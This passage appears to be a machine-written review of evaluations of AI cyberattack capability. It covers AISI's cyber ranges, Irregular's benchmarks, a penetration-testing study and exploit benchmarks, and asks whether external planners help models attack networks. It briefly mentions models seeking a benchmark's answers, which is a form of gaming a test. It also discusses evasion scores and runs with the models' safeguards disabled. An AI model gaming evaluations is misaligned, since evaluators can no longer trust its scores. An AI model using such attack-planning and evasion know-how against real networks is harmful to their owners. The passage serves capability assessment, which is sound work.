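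The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that it has only 7 steps, but it proved harder than The Last Ones. Folkerts and colleagues found that the most recent models they studied averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview also failed at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint then finished the range in 3 of 10 runs.

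The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard an attack is to plan or carry out, because a designer can describe the same work as three steps or ten.

AISI credits the later Mythos results to the newer checkpoint and says that capability can jump sharply without a new model release. If a company picks a scaffold to make up for a model's weaknesses, an update may remove those weaknesses within months.

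Both ranges were easier targets than a well-run company network because they lacked defenders and defensive tools, and because AISI had put a route in each for a model to find.

### Zero Energy

AISI's third published range, Zero Energy, removes the planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, a simulated company network that follows many recommended defensive practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

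AISI tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The runs are few, but they make a true success rate much below 70% unlikely for either Astra model.

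GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Dividing median cost by median time gives about $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra and $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model's runs seem to have cost less mainly because they were shorter.

The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The network contained no deliberate weakness, so the models had to find routes that its builders did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April, when a model had only just finished a small and weakly defended network.

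Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one. First, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which would normally block most such requests.

Second, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the attacker more access at the start than AISI had intended. This is the most awkward of the three, because getting a first foothold is often a large part of attacking a well-defended network. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error alone was not enough to make the range easy. Repeating the test with the error corrected would show how much it mattered.

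Third, nobody was defending the network. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, plenty of time for a team as alert as the water utility's in CISA's exercise to stop it. A team that ignored its alerts, as the government organisation's did, might not have stopped it.

### The same model against fully hardened targets

Irregular found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the model's 11 successes on Zero Energy because the two tests have different requirements.

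Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives a security objective that the evaluators can verify. There is no planted vulnerability, so success may require finding a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the product's makers. Other challenges require exploiting a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration.

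GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sorted them in advance by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so Irregular's predictions were only a rough guide below the top level. The new vulnerabilities Astra found were real. One was in a widely used open-source database and could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. The browser attack would not have been enough against an ordinary user, because Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a protective layer. Irregular is reporting all the vulnerabilities to the people responsible for the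 products.

A company network can follow many good practices and still be easier to enter than a hardened product, because the attacker can look for the weakest of many machines, accounts and settings, and one overlooked combination may be enough. Builders can also check a single product more thoroughly than they can check every way the parts of a network interact. The attacker in Zero Energy began with some access too, including the access it got by mistake.

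Different time and token limits may also explain some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days on Zero Energy, and Irregular's assessment gives no limits for its own runs.

OpenAI uses the word "hardened" to define "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened, critical systems, or by carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The second route in effect describes an attacker that needs no external planner. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support a Critical rating for both Astra models.

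Irregular's other two suites are more informative about planning. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete a multi-stage attack, adapting its plan and recovering from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On isolated network-attack tasks, the rate rose only from 94% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol could already perform most of the individual steps, so the larger gain was in combining them.

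Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so it often failed at attacks it was able to carry out. A planner that made its runs more consistent would be useful even if it didn't help the model solve any new scenarios.

GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's isolated evasion tasks, nearly the same as its predecessor's 51%. Evasion was of no use on Zero Energy because nobody was monitoring it, but it would matter a great deal on a monitored network.

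### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten professional testers on a university's working network, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, found 9 valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

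This test is the closest of these to ordinary penetration testing, but the systems were looking for vulnerabilities and did not have to carry a single attack through to a goal. The comparison with professionals is also much better evidence than an hourly price alone, which is all the Cochise study could offer. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, and the researchers put the cost of a professional at $60 an hour.

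About 18% of ARTEMIS's reports were invalid, and AI agents in general raised more false alarms than people did. The agents also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface, a weakness Wang and colleagues had noted in executors. However, ARTEMIS could follow up several findings at once.

ARTEMIS, though, adds a scaffold to the model. The scaffold creates sub-agents as needed, writes instructions for each one, and checks reported vulnerabilities in a separate stage. General agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals on the same network, so the scaffold made a large difference on a real network with the models of 2025. We can't tell from the study whether it still would with GPT-6 Astra.

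### Exploits for old and new vulnerabilities

An agent that plans well still needs working exploits, and failure to build them was the most common problem in Yu and colleagues' study. Two benchmarks test exploit building on its own.

ExploitBench contains 20 serious vulnerabilities from 13 releases of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to the security company MindFort, an agent must run code of its own choosing in a real copy of the browser to pass. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

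Astra scored 39.0% on the version rebuilt with recent vulnerabilities, according to noze. The two scores alone don't separate the effect of Astra having learned about the older vulnerabilities in training from the effect of harder tasks. A better test would compare scores on old and new vulnerabilities that experts had judged equally difficult, or use a model whose training ended before either set appeared.

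Even if the whole drop came from memory, the lower score would still be the better estimate of how Astra performs on new vulnerabilities, and 39% is a high success rate. The higher score still matters to organisations that are slow to install updates, because attackers can use old vulnerabilities against them, as they did at Equifax.

ExploitGym, the benchmark whose answers the models were seeking at Hugging Face, is much larger, with 898 tasks. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on it and calls it the hardest of the three tests, although the model's score on the rebuilt ExploitBench is slightly lower.

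The 42.4% is compatible with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, which implies that its models had already solved 700 of the tasks, or 78%, before the incident. That count includes every task that any OpenAI model had ever solved, so a single model's score is normally lower. Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench is lower than its 9 scenarios out of 10 for the same reason.

Neither benchmark provides much evidence about planning a path through a network, but both are indirectly relevant to the value of a planner. As models get better at writing exploits, fewer attacks should fail for lack of an exploit, and choosing the right target becomes a larger part of the remaining difficulty.

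### What is left for an external planner to do

Much of the evidence in favour of external planners comes from models that could not keep track of a long attack, such as Sonnet 4.5, which CheckMate used. AISI estimates that Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, succeeds 80% of the time on security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI could not establish how sharply the success rates of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 fall on longer tasks, because these models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

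The Zero Energy results further weaken the case for a separate planner. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took almost two days, and an agent that abandoned half-finished attempts as often as Claude Code did in 2025 would have been unlikely to reach the goal every time. This inference assumes that AISI's scaffold for Zero Energy was about as simple as the one it used for short tasks. If the scaffold kept a task tree or a graph of the network for the model, it would account for part of the result.

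A fixed library of actions is also poorly suited to a network with no planted route. Incalmo's task agents and many of CheckMate's actions use programs prepared in advance for known weaknesses, whereas the models on Zero Energy invented some of their methods during the attack. A planner could still record what such an attack had found and what remained to try, but it would have to accept new actions as well as new facts while the attack was running. CheckMate can fill in the effect of an action already in its library, but this does not add a new action.

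A planner might still save time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of the median time, so a typical run included many hours of work that better luck or direction could avoid. CheckMate roughly halved Claude Code's cost and time on applications that both could break into. A planner might do the same for Astra, but it could also hinder the model, as databases of attack knowledge hindered several systems in Peng and colleagues' tests.

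Zero Energy cannot show whether a planner raises Astra's success rate, because Astra already succeeded in all 12 runs. Testing a planner with GPT-5.6 Sol would reveal more, because it failed every attempt even though Irregular's results suggest that it can perform most individual network attacks. If it succeeded with a planner, poor planning must have at least partly caused its earlier failures. If it still failed, it more likely could not find or exploit the weaknesses. Giving GLM-5.2 a planner on The Last Ones could likewise explain why it stalled after step 11.

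Nobody appears to have run these comparisons. The main tests of Incalmo used Sonnet 4, those of CheckMate used Sonnet 4.5, and the newest models tested with an expert's plan date from late 2025. The published results for the Astra models compare different models, not the same model with and without a planner. There is also no comparison with a classical planner given a full description of the network, although the network's owner could supply that description.

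Such experiments would be more useful if they included active defenders. An attacker that may set off an alarm at any moment has to weigh the value of each scan against the risk of discovery, as a POMDP planner does explicitly. Astra's unchanged evasion score is a reason to doubt that current models do this well by themselves, and a planner might help.

Planners may also be more worthwhile for cheap models than for the best ones. At the prices AISI quotes, a run on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, but a company could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Small models did well in Incalmo when they only had to choose among whole tasks. If a planner and prepared actions could bring a model at DeepSeek's price up to the level of an unaided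 frontier model, that would matter to most organisations that would pay for such tests, and to the attackers they are preparing for.
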